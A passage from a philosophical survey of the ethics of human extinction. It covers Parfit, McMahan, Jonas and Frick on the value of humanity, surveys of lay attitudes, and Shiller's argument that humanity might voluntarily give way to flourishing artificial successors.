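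Parfit worried about people noticing that some bad policies are worse for nobody. He remarked that those who decide on nuclear energy should, if possible, not find this out, because they would be more likely to choose rightly if they falsely believed that a policy that would cause catastrophes centuries later was against its victims' interests. In a later talk, he defended his No-Difference view, that bad effects are just as bad, and the acts that cause them just as wrong, when they are worse for no one. If this is right, the fact that breaching a duty would be worse for no one is no reason to take the duty less seriously. But Parfit was talking about people who will exist and have worse lives or die early, and one can accept the No-Difference view about them without thinking it wrong to have no successors.

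### From a worse outcome to a wrong act

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) tries to extend this idea to extinction. During the Cold War, some people thought the risk of nuclear war was worth taking for the sake of later generations, who would otherwise live under Soviet domination. If the gamble failed and humanity ended, those generations would lose nothing, because they would never exist. McMahan replies that most of the people who later lived under Soviet domination would owe their existence to it (the non-identity problem), so our reason for sparing future people that life must be largely impersonal. He thinks that, from an impersonal point of view, it must matter more that future people exist than that they live in freedom.

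This last step is less secure than it looks. Parfit's principle Q is also impersonal, and it gives us a reason to prefer free people to the same number of oppressed people, but it does not apply when the alternative is nobody. Frick's contrastive reasons don't apply in that case either.

McMahan's other argument uses the idea, which Parfit shares, that if creating a miserable person harms her, creating a happy person benefits her. Most of us accept that there is a moral reason to benefit people, so McMahan concludes that there is a moral reason to create happy ones. (He later came to regard this reason as impersonal.) He considers three ways of resisting the conclusion:

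- We might have reasons to avoid harming people but none to benefit them. Then it wouldn't be wrong to let everyone's quality of life fall steeply, even if we could easily prevent it, so long as people only lost happiness and did not suffer.
- We might be responsible only for what we do and not for what we fail to do. Then it wouldn't be wrong to let someone come to harm.
- An act might be wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone. McMahan calls this the Complainant Requirement, and it is close to Parfit's No Complainants Claim. It implies that we may choose a slight benefit for ourselves over a high quality of life for all later generations, because different people would live under each policy.

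McMahan is right that the Complainant Requirement has trouble with choices like Deplete. Rejecting it allows that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone, but we still need a reason to think that ending humanity is such an act. In the argument from additional lives, that reason comes from the fifth premise, that we have a moral reason to bring about better outcomes. Here Mogensen assumes only that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what we ought to do, which leaves room for rights, promises and other considerations.

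How much this reason weighs in Parfit's thousand-year case depends on whether we may add up different people's lives. If eight billion people each gained 900 years, they would gain 7.2 trillion years of life in total. Sagan's 500 trillion people, living 100 years each, would have 50,000 trillion, almost seven thousand times as much. Even if such a future had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss would be about seven times the gain. A contractualist who compares people one at a time doesn't add up these years, and so may reach the opposite verdict.

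Someone could accept the totals and still think that nobody has to give up nine centuries of life to make the world better. That is a reasonable limit on what morality can demand of one person, but it may not excuse the group. Humanity could continue if a few million people declined the treatment and had children while billions of others took it. If nobody volunteered, people could draw lots or compensate those who gave up the long life. The people in Parfit's case would have to explain why they didn't try to arrange this, and "we each preferred to live longer" is a weak answer if so much was at stake. Forcing anyone to have a child would be much harder to justify, since people keep their rights over their own bodies even when violating them would lead to a better outcome.

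### The repugnant conclusion

Valuing a population by adding up whatever makes its members' lives worth living leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit’s Puzzle*, gives an example in which ten billion excellent lives are worse by this measure than a vastly larger number that are barely worth living.

The conclusion is hard to avoid even if we don't assume that only total welfare matters. Suppose there are ten billion people at level 100, and we add another ten billion at level 10. By the second premise, this makes the world better. If everyone were at 60 instead, total welfare would be about a tenth higher and the inequality would disappear, which seems better again. A world with twenty billion people at 60 is therefore better than one with ten billion at 100. If we repeat these steps, adding people at lower and lower levels, we end up with an enormous population whose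 lives are only just worth living. This is a version of what Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox.

One response is that a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. If the critical level is 4, we subtract 4 from each person's welfare before adding up, so Conserve scores 5, No Children 3 and Deplete 2. Many people would find this ranking attractive, because it prefers a flourishing child to no child and no child to a poorly-off one. But it implies that adding someone at level 3, who is glad to be alive, makes the world worse. If most of Sagan's 500 trillion future people were at that level, their lives would count in favour of extinction.

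Another response is to limit how much value extra happy lives can add in any period. Parfit rejected the version that sets no limit on the badness of suffering. On that version, as the population grew, extra happy lives would eventually add almost nothing, while extra wretched lives would keep making things worse. A large enough world would then be bad overall even if only a tiny proportion of its people were wretched.

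A defender of humanity's survival doesn't have to settle this dispute. The Repugnant Conclusion compares a huge population with a smaller and happier one, whereas extinction leaves no later population. Someone can deny that any number of barely good lives could outweigh ten billion excellent ones and still think it better for 500 trillion people to live well than for nobody to live. But the argument from additional lives is so powerful because the numbers are huge, and the more we limit the importance of numbers, the more easily other considerations can outweigh the argument.

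### Would everyone have to have children?

If each additional good life makes the world better, people seem to have a reason to keep having children. John Q (2026) argues in *Utilitarianism* that utilitarian thinking about population went wrong with Sidgwick. The argument is part of a critique of pro-natalism, which encourages people to have more children.

Sidgwick didn't think anyone had to have children. He uses celibacy as an example of an act that is permissible for one person but would be disastrous if everyone did it. An army might break a bridge by marching across it, but it doesn't follow that a single traveller has any tendency to break it. Someone may choose celibacy if she has good grounds to believe that few others will, and she can accept that anyone else with the same grounds may do so too.

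Lying is different, according to Sidgwick, since people tell the truth partly because they think lying is wrong. If everyone knew that lying was permissible, the habit of truthfulness would decay. The desire to marry and have children doesn't depend on thinking celibacy wrong, so people can openly permit celibacy without putting the species at risk. Feinberg's ascetics and the thousand-year people can't use this excuse, because they know that nobody else is going to have children.

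Sidgwick wrote when people thought the population was more likely to grow too much than too little, so his excuse would weaken if births fell far enough. The excuse also addresses only the worry about extinction. If we judge by total welfare, a couple who could have another happy child with little burden on anyone would still have a reason to do so, however many other people had children.

A defender can add that having large families is a very inefficient way to act on this reason. One more child adds one life, plus any descendants she has. If Sagan's future is possible, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion adds 500,000 expected lives without requiring anyone to become a parent. The argument therefore mainly gives societies a reason to prevent catastrophes. Individuals still have some reason to have children, but their other reasons may easily outweigh it.

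### Would the future be good?

The argument's first premise, that future lives will on the whole be worth living, may be the hardest to establish. Mogensen points out that Parfit, in the last book published in his lifetime, said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher Toby Ord describes humanity's vast prospects as "potential, not prophecy". Benatar is much more pessimistic and thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or even no more conscious life.

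Other doubts concern how our survival would affect other beings. The philosopher Paul Taylor suggested that the rest of the living world would most likely greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" Another philosopher, Todd May, thinks we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably torment more. Our record with animals may also be a bad sign for how we would treat artificial minds, whose welfare could change the ranking altogether. Sidgwick avoided part of this problem by assuming that human happiness is superior to that of animals, but that assumption doesn't settle how much animal suffering human happiness could outweigh.

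The large numbers make these doubts more serious. Losing 500 trillion lives is a catastrophe if those lives are good on balance, but if they are bad on balance, or cause more suffering than they contain happiness, their number is an overwhelming reason to prevent them. Someone who is unsure can't assume the better case.

One reply is that extinction is irreversible. If people survive and learn that the future will be terrible, they may be able to change course, but nobody could correct a mistaken decision to end humanity. This favours waiting only if later generations would have the power and the will to act on what they learned. Pessimists doubt that they would, since people already know a great deal about how they treat animals. We would also have to compare the human future with what would happen to other animals in our absence because, as Mogensen notes, an engineered pandemic that killed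 every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related species.

### What people think about extinction

Sidgwick and Parfit described their own judgements, and psychologists have since asked whether other people share them. To find out, they need to separate the loss of the future from harm to the living, as Jonathan Schell did in *The fate of the Earth* (1982). He first imagined a nuclear war that killed most people but left a few million survivors, then a substance that sterilised everyone but otherwise left them unharmed. The substance would end humanity without causing anyone to die early.

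Schubert and colleagues turned Parfit's comparison into an experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

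Other participants considered variations on the catastrophe, including one that sterilised 80% or 100% of people instead of killing them. The study included 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows how many of those who answered the second question found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23.5% | 18.8% |
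| Catastrophe sterilises people | 46.6% | 28.8% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50.3% | 39.5% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 76.7% | 66.9% |

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would disagree with him. When the catastrophe killed people, fewer than a quarter of participants in either the British or the American group shared his view. When it sterilised them instead, that proportion doubled in the British group. The increase in the American group was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Telling participants that the future would be wonderful had the largest effect, which suggests that for many of them the value of survival depends on how good future lives would be.

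The sterilisation version comes closest to Parfit's thousand-year case, but it still harms the living. It sterilises people without their consent. If it affects everyone, the last generation will also have nobody younger to look after them. Some participants may have found universal sterilisation uniquely bad for this reason, rather than because of the future lives that would be lost.

People's answers to the question may also understate how much they care about the future. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20% would. Someone could think that losing all later generations makes those final deaths two or three times as bad, and still judge the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying to be greater. People who did not find extinction uniquely bad may therefore still think the loss of future lives is very bad.

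In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly whether extinction would be bad. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants considered extinction bad even without suffering, and worse if it was painful. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and our failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations. However, participants were rating a list of reasons written by the researchers, so they may have endorsed this duty without having a view about whom we would wrong by breaking it.

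People don't set their priorities by Sagan's arithmetic. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, yet in one survey Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty and homelessness. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size didn't change the priority they gave it. People may doubt that they could do much to help, or think that those who are suffering now come first.

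Torres used Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* to announce a survey of philosophers. A commenter noticed that one of the survey's statements, that a world without humanity would be good, was ambiguous. It could mean that such a world would be good in itself, or that it would be better than a world with people in it.

Surveys like these can show that a philosopher is mistaken to say that everybody finds painless extinction terrible, or that nobody does, but not which judgement is right. Schubert and colleagues suspect that the answers people gave without a reminder of the long term were not their considered views. Participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad if they saw the reminder, and also if they did better on a test of reflective thinking. But a reminder can also push people towards the answer they think the researcher wants, and careful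 thinkers can share a mistake. The studies also asked mainly how bad extinction would be. To test the No Complainants Claim, researchers would have to describe an extinction that everyone freely chooses and nobody suffers from, then ask separately whether it would be bad, whether it would be wrong, and whether it would wrong anyone.

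## The view that humanity itself is worth preserving

Someone who wants humanity to survive only because future lives would be good has no particular reason to want a long human history. Suppose many trillions of happy people could live either all at once, after which humanity would die out, or one generation after another over a vast stretch of time, and would be equally happy either way. Frick points out that if we care only about the number of happy lives, the short history is no worse than the long one. He thinks this overlooks the value of humanity itself. Decades earlier, the philosopher Hans Jonas also argued that there ought to be human beings, and denied that this depends on how happy they would be.

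### Jonas's imperative

Jonas (1972) observed in *Technology and Responsibility* that earlier ethics, with rules such as "love thy neighbour", had always dealt with people alive at the same time and had taken for granted that there would be people. Modern technology made that assumption unsafe, because it could damage the whole biosphere and with it the conditions for human life. He therefore proposed a new imperative, meant for public policy rather than private conduct. One version reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

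Jonas thought that nobody could derive this from Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could consistently will everyone to follow. Kant's test presupposes a community of rational agents and concerns what they could all do. But we can think without contradiction that humanity will end, or that people now alive might secure their happiness through the non-existence of later generations. On this reading, the thousand-year people could pass Kant's test. The command that the series of generations should go on must come from outside that series, and Jonas concluded that its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical".

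He did not base it on welfare either. He held that humanity ought to continue even if there were always more unhappiness than happiness and more immorality than morality. He thought we must preserve "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", meaning the existence of beings who can have obligations.

Jonas also discussed something close to Parfit's thousand-year case. If biologists one day found a way to postpone death indefinitely, people would have to stop procreating. Eventually there would be only old people who already knew one another, and nobody would ever again see the world for the first time. He suspected that this would be a loss, though he insisted that he was only raising the question. His imperative clearly counts against the choice in Parfit's case, since after a thousand years there would be nobody left to have obligations. But if the treatment let people live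 for as long as the Earth remained habitable, there would still be people to have obligations, and they could fulfill the duty to ensure that human beings exist without producing future generations.

### A duty to the "Idea of Man"

Jonas set out the metaphysics in a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. As *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) explains, he thought traditional ethics ties rights to reciprocity between people who can deal with one another. We can't deal with people who don't exist yet, so he looked for a basis for responsibility that involves no rights. He wrote that we are "not responsible to the future human individuals but to the Idea of Man". He also declined to rely on a right of future people to be happy, because he considered happiness too uncertain a measure of a truly human life.

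This avoids the difficulty about No Children, but it also means that the duty is not a directed one, because an idea can't suffer a wrong or accept an apology. Jonas's argument for the duty runs roughly as follows:

1. Every living thing strives to stay alive, so there are purposes in nature.
2. Having purposes is good in itself. Anyone who denies this has the purpose of denying purpose, which is paradoxical.
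3. If something is good in itself, it ought to exist, and this becomes an obligation for any being who can recognise it and act on it.
4. Human beings are the only such beings we know of, because only they can take responsibility for things regardless of their own interests.
5. There can be no responsibility without beings capable of it, so those who have this capacity must make sure that others will have it in future.

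Many philosophers would object that facts about what living things do can't tell us what ought to exist. Jonas answered that the modern separation of fact from value is itself a metaphysical theory, which science has not established. *Responsibility*, a chapter on his philosophy, treats his attempt to undo this separation as the centre of his ethics. But even if his opponents also rely on metaphysics, his own could still be false. A deer's struggle to survive shows that survival matters to the deer, but not that it matters whether there are any deer.

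Jonas's main evidence was the newborn baby, whose mere breathing seems to oblige the people around it to look after it. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no such responsibility, and that even one such person would mean his theory isn't universally valid. This standard is too strict, since it would let a single dissenter refute almost any moral judgement. A more serious problem is that the baby already exists, so the example may show that we must care for the children we have, but not that we must have any. By Jonas's own account, a being has a claim on me when it is vulnerable and within my power, and neither a child who is never conceived nor the Idea of Man is vulnerable.

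Jonas needs the fifth step to close this gap, but it probably doesn't. A lifeguard has to watch the swimmers while the pool is open, but this duty doesn't require anyone to keep the pool open. Perhaps responsibility likewise binds us only while we exist. Jonas might reply that other living things would still need someone to take responsibility for them. But people do so much damage to other species that our extinction might be best for them.

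At the end of his 1972 address, Jonas admitted that he was stuck on how to find a foundation for ethics, because he thought modern science had destroyed the idea of an objective norm just when people most needed one. He wondered whether any ethics could restrain humanity's extreme powers without a sense of the sacred, but he thought philosophers had to try.

### Frick on final value

Frick's argument needs less metaphysics, because it starts from things people already value for their own sake, such as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He thinks humanity belongs among them because people can use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and appreciate art, pursue science and have a sense of their own history. If humanity does have this final value, we should respond to it as we do to other things that have it, which includes wanting it to last.

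Frick draws here on Scheffler, who sees a close connection between valuing something and wanting to preserve it. It is hard to make sense of someone who claims to value many things but sees no reason to preserve any of them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly defended what he called a conservative attitude, on which we should cherish particular valuable things and not just the value they contain. If a town could replace its old library with a slightly better one, the townspeople would still have some reason to keep the old one. Handfield, in *A good exit*, compares this attitude to a moral constraint, because it directly requires us to look after valuable things rather than to produce as much value as possible. Cohen admitted that other considerations can outweigh it.

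On this basis, each generation has a reason to keep humanity going, though not necessarily a decisive one. The reason is impersonal, so unanimous consent doesn't remove it. It also isn't a reason to make humanity larger, just as treasuring a cathedral isn't a reason to want a second one. Frick can therefore care about humanity's survival without giving up the intuition of neutrality.

In practice, this reason rarely applies to individuals. If plenty of other people are having children, humanity will continue whatever Ada does, so its final value gives her no reason to avoid No Children. But if humanity's survival depended on her, she would have a reason to choose either Conserve or Deplete over No Children, and Frick's contrastive reason would favour Conserve over Deplete. Together, these reasons support having Bea, provided they outweigh the two units of welfare Ada would give up.

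### White rhinoceroses and jazz

In his 2002 paper *On Becoming Extinct*, James Lenman asks why it should matter, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, whether humanity ends sooner or later, since it will end at some point whatever we do. It may be good that there are white rhinoceroses, but it isn't obvious that it would be better if they existed for more of the Earth's history. Similarly, people who are glad that there is jazz don't usually think it a pity that there was none in the sixteenth century. If valuing jazz meant wanting it to exist for as much of history as possible, they ought to regret its late arrival as much as an early end.

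Frick answers that valuing something for its own sake mainly involves preserving it, not spreading it over as much of history as possible. In the sixteenth century, there was no jazz to preserve, but if the tradition were dying out now, people who value it would have a reason to keep playing and teaching it. Similarly, we have a reason to protect white rhinoceroses because they exist now, even though the species won't last forever, just as a doctor has a reason to treat a patient who will eventually die of something.

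This explains why people at a given time should keep humanity going, but it doesn't clearly explain why anyone comparing two complete histories should prefer the longer one. Handfield describes two such histories. In one, humanity has about the population of New York at any time and doesn't last long. In the other, it has only about the population of the English town of Swindon at any time but lasts far longer. Each person in one history has a counterpart in the other whose life is neither better nor worse, and neither history ends horribly. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either.

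People often think that a long life is better than a short one, even if both contain similar achievements. Mozart and Haydn wrote comparably large amounts of music, but Mozart died young, and Haydn's much longer life seems the better one to have had. This may be because a human life has a normal span. Lenman doubts that a species has one. Our time would count as humanity's childhood if people are still around in many thousands of years, and as its old age if they disappear tomorrow.

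Frick could accept this and still criticise the people at the end of the shorter history. If they could have kept humanity going and let it die out for no good reason, they failed to cherish something valuable in their care. Since he ties the value of outcomes to our reasons, he can also say that a longer history is better from the standpoint of people who can still choose it. Someone outside history, with no humanity to look after, might have no reason to prefer it.

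### The forest and its trees

Frick says that we can cherish or respect something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, asks what "it" refers to. If humanity is all human beings taken together, there can't be more than one humanity, since even populations on different planets would be parts of the same whole. Frick's remark makes better sense if it is about individual humans. But if we can respect the value of humans without creating more of them, we can respect that value while humanity dies out. Frick told her that he did not intend this conclusion.

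We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another one. But humans die, so Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest instead. Preserving a forest doesn't require planting a second forest, but it does require planting new trees, because the existing ones will die. Likewise, we can't prolong humanity without creating more humans.

The comparison is meant to show a difficulty for Frick, but he could also use it to reply. He can say that the final value belongs to the forest and not to each tree. A forester then has a reason to replace trees that die, but no reason to plant them more densely than the forest needs. Similarly, people would have a reason to create enough successors to keep humanity going, but no reason to create as many as possible. Frick does have to accept that valuing individual people would not be enough to give us this reason, and that humanity has value over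 and above its members.

Finneron-Burns compares asking how many people make up humanity to asking how many trees make a forest. If a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could feed themselves but never rebuild a population, the species would not yet be extinct, but most of what people want to preserve would already be gone. No exact number marks the threshold. We can still tell when humanity is being lost, just as a forester can tell that a forest is dying without knowing how many trees make one. The lack of an exact threshold would matter more if someone proposed to let the population shrink as far as possible without losing humanity's final value.

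### How much is humanity worth?

Even if humanity has final value, it may not have very much. Handfield imagines that a meteorite is about to kill everyone and destroy everything people have made. The paintings and sculptures in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some time after the last human has died, but only if one person is kicked hard in the shins. He finds it very hard to believe that saving the collection would be worth the kick. Frick can reply that a gallery no one will ever visit is a poor model for humanity, because people can appreciate what they are and what they do. But he would still need to say how much humanity's continued existence is worth.

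Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, turns this into a general argument against Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, who all think humanity's survival has some value in addition to the welfare of future people. He prefers the view that only this welfare matters. He begins with a future in which everyone will always be miserable. He thinks extinction would clearly be better, and that only an extreme theory could deny it. Jonas comes close to such a theory when he says humanity should go on even if unhappiness always prevails, although he also asks for "genuine human life".

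Frick doesn't go nearly as far. He thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not to make sure it "grimly soldiers on", and that this reason would presumably lose its force if our descendants' lives were not worth living. The difficult cases are futures that are partly good and partly bad. Suppose there will be 1,000 more people, each with a life that is either just worth living (+1) or just not worth living (−1). Extinction counts as 0. The last two columns add either 100 or 200 for the value of humanity's survival.

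| Good lives | Bad lives | Welfare alone | With 100 added | With 200 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 | 198 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 | −800 |

If only welfare matters, survival is better than extinction when there are more good lives than bad ones. If survival is worth an extra 100, it is better when there are more than 450 good lives, and if it is worth an extra 200, when there are more than 400. Fanciullo argues that nobody could justify choosing one of these figures over another. A defender could avoid choosing by saying that survival has extra value only if total welfare is not negative. But then the extra value would change the verdict only when good and bad lives exactly balance. It would hardly seem worth believing in, since turning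 a single good life into a bad one would cancel it.

He also considers the reply that survival and extinction might be only roughly comparable. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Similarly, a future with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But if a future with 1,000 bad lives is definitely worse than extinction, a defender of this reply still has to say at what point between 501 and 1,000 bad lives the rough comparability ends, and any answer seems arbitrary.

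Fanciullo concedes that this doesn't prove such views false, because humanity's survival might have a definite value that we can't work out. He thinks it should make us suspicious of them, especially since the view that only welfare matters gives straightforward answers. But the same difficulty arises whenever we care about more than one thing. Most people think that keeping promises and preventing pain both matter, but they can't say exactly how much pain they would have to prevent to justify breaking a promise. The welfare-only view also has a problem, because adding up welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

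His argument against the conditional version is weaker still, because it compares survival only with extinction and assumes that nobody has to give anything up for humanity to survive. In Parfit's thousand-year case, people must give up centuries of life to keep humanity going. If their descendants would certainly have good lives, a conditional view that gives survival great value whenever future welfare is not negative could require that sacrifice. Survival would lose this value if the descendants were going to be miserable, but the view would still make much more difference here than it does in the table.

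Frick faces his own problem, because on his account happy lives give us no reason that could offset the bad ones. If 990 of the 1,000 people would have good lives and ten would have bad ones, adding up welfare clearly favors survival, but Frick sees ten complaints against it. To justify survival, humanity's final value must outweigh whatever remains of those complaints after he discounts them. If humanity lasts for a very long time, there will be very many of these complaints, so its final value would have to be considerable.

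### When ending sooner would be better

Handfield thinks that even people who value additional lives will one day have an impartial reason to end humanity. He assumes only that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it would be sufficiently well off, and better for it not to exist if everyone would be sufficiently badly off. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swells into a red giant in about five billion years. People might move to other stars, but those will eventually go out too. If humanity lasts long enough, every generation after some point is bound to have wretched lives.

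The people alive at that time may still want successors. Handfield represents each generation's wellbeing as w = p + s, where p is the value of the goods it produces and enjoys itself, and s is the value of the goods it gets from later generations that carry on its projects. Suppose that p is 5, and that having successors would raise s from 0 to 3. Having children would then raise the generation's wellbeing from 5 to 8. But the children would live on a dying planet with nobody to follow them, so their p would be −6, their s would be 0, and their wellbeing would be −6.

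Some generation has to be the last, so postponing the end only passes this misfortune on to others. Yet reasons based on what is better or worse for particular people always favour postponing it. The older generation benefits from having successors, and because of the non-identity problem, the successors can't complain that anyone has made them worse off. Handfield calls the conflict tragic because people would have strong personal reasons to continue humanity even though it would be impartially better if they did not.

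A reason like Cohen's to preserve what we have would still count in favour of continuing. But Handfield argues that this reason doesn't grow much stronger over time, while the reasons to stop will grow far stronger as conditions worsen. Frick could agree, since his own reason for continuing gives way when future lives would not be worth living. Jonas would find it harder to agree, unless he held that people on a dying planet could no longer live a genuinely human life.

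Handfield suggests that humanity might also have a reason to stop existing if it had passed its peak. He takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who remarks that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last few fights. If human achievement were bound to decline, perhaps further generations would make humanity's overall record worse. But humanity, unlike Ali, can't retire without ceasing to exist. If later people would enjoy their lives, it seems perverse to prevent them from existing because their achievements would be lesser than ours.

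None of this supports ending humanity soon. Handfield thinks that even if nuclear war or climate change made life terrible for ten or twenty generations, their suffering would not be enough to show that humanity ought to end, as long as their descendants had some chance of recovering. The question will become pressing only when there is no realistic hope of better times. He expects that people will then find it hard to admit that humanity should end, because they will lose the most by being the last generation.

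## Whether AI successors would count as future generations

No one comes after Handfield's last generation. If AI systems replaced humanity, someone might still exist afterwards, with a life that could go well or badly. Under the No Complainants Claim, the people in Parfit's thousand-year case did nothing wrong because no one came after them. AI successors could have complaints, for example if the way we built them made them suffer. If we built them to flourish, a defender of replacement could say that we had done exactly what we owe to future generations.

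Suppose Ada has a fourth option, Successors. She has no child but builds an artificial being called Dot, without reducing her own welfare. Dot is conscious, and its life goes very well.

| Option | Ada | Bea | Cora | Dot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 5 | 8 | Ω | Ω | 13 |
| Deplete | 6 | Ω | 4 | Ω | 10 |
| No Children | 7 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 7 |
| Successors | 7 | Ω | Ω | 9 | 16 |

Successors, or (7, Ω, Ω, 9), has the highest total and the highest average, 8. It still comes first if we subtract a critical level of 4 from each life. Parfit's principle Q didn't apply to No Children, which contains only one person. But if Dot counts as a person, Conserve and Successors each contain two, so Q applies and favours Successors. Several principles that didn't count against extinction therefore support replacement.

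Of course, the table simply assumes that Dot has any welfare at all, and that it would have more than Bea.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that the duties towards future generations that most people already accept support replacing humanity. He assumes we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for relationships. He also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse. Evolution favoured survival over well-being, so we have bodies that age and hurt, desires we can't fulfil, and a tendency to be cruel to one another.

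His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who they will be.
2. If we accept this, we should also accept that we ought to greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if our choice affects who they will be.
3. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
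4. Creating them instead of human children need not cost us much.
5. So we should let the human species die out and devote its resources to artificial beings.

Shiller calls the principle in the first step Future Nonmaleficence, the one in the second step Future Beneficence, and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Future Nonmaleficence condemns Deplete, and most people who worry about climate change accept something like it. The second step is more controversial, because many people think it is worse to lower someone's well-being than to fail to raise it. Shiller replies that this distinction can't be drawn in non-identity cases. Ada can't lower Bea's welfare or raise Cora's by choosing between them, because she can only bring about a life at 8 or a life at 4. So a rule against lowering later people's welfare must be a rule against choosing a lower level over a higher one,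 which is also a rule in favour of choosing the higher one.

Someone might reply that we must not make the future worse than it is already going to be, but need not make it better. Shiller thinks this fails when the future depends heavily on our choice, because it then has no default course. He adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the future does some harm, so we could hardly justify any such policy if benefits carried no weight.

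Neither argument fully connects the two principles. Benefits might offset harms without being reasons in their own right, as Frick says of the good and bad things in a possible life. Meyer's threshold of decent welfare also separates the two principles. If a decent life starts at a welfare level of 5, having Bea completely satisfies the duty, and Ada needn't ask whether some other being could live at 9.

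Shiller also compares his argument with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select the possible child they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it doesn't matter morally that the artificial child is made of silicon. He thinks the case for replacement is stronger than the case for selecting one child, because the benefits would continue through every later generation.

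### The limits of the proposal

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. He doesn't want anyone to impose replacement by force or to commit suicide. Humanity could end within a generation if people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or it could dwindle over several generations. He doesn't say that anyone should stop people from having human children, and he allows that a right to reproductive freedom may make it permissible to have them.

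One objection is that imperfections make our lives better, because it is valuable to achieve things that are hard for us. Shiller answers that we could give artificial beings any imperfections that have this effect. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery, and we don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later. Another objection is that we could try to perfect humans instead. But Shiller expects it to be easier to create new beings than to repair human bodies, which did not evolve to be easy to repair, and even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and land.

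He also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. Humans share much the same physiology and goals, so he thinks we could make artificial beings far more varied than we are. If the species had value of its own, a token number of people in small communities could preserve it.

This last suggestion concedes more than Shiller seems to think. If small communities of humans remain, humanity hasn't gone extinct, and the question becomes how many humans there should be. Frick might accept quite a small population, but its members would need enough independence to keep their own arts, sciences and institutions going. That might be difficult if they lived on whatever resources much more powerful beings left them.

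### Which premise each position rejects

People who accept the argument from additional lives have the least room to disagree. If good lives make the world better, and Dot's life is better than Bea's, then 16 is better than 13. They can't rank human happiness above Dot's, as Sidgwick ranked it above animal happiness, because Shiller's successors would equal or surpass us in every mental capacity. To defend keeping humanity, they have to dispute the factual claims in the third step or point out that rights limit how we may bring about better outcomes.

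The view that people who are never born have claims gives Bea a claim to exist, but it presumably gives one to possible AIs such as Dot too. Under Conserve, Dot has an unmet claim to a life worth 9, whereas the largest unmet claim under Successors is Bea's, to a life worth 8. By this comparison, Successors is the best option as long as claims to exist have any weight, because Ada is no worse off under it. So this view condemns replacement here only if Bea has a claim to exist and Dot does not.

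Frick accepts only part of the second step. His Selection Requirement gives Ada a reason to create Dot rather than Bea if she is going to create someone, but no reason to create Dot rather than nobody. So his objection to replacement has to rest on humanity's final value. Finneron-Burns's contractualism conflicts more fully with the second step. Nobody bears a burden if Ada never builds Dot, so nobody could reject a principle that allowed people to keep having human children.

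Those who think the duty is owed to past or living people can object to the fourth step, since replacement might leave the living much worse off and frustrate the hopes of some of their forebears. Shiller replies that the last humans need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Scheffler's examples suggest that this would console some people more than others. A physicist could expect AI systems to carry on her work, but a cancer researcher could not look forward to helping later patients if there were no more humans.

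Shiller identifies three ways sceptics might disagree. They could deny that we will ever create artificial minds, or that we could know we had done so. They could hold that something about us is irreplaceable, though he considers it arbitrary to say this is because we are the product of natural forces. Or they could say that we owe future generations very little, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. But Frick's and Finneron-Burns's views are less extreme, since they deny only that we have a duty to create the best-off successors we can.

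### What "humanity" covers

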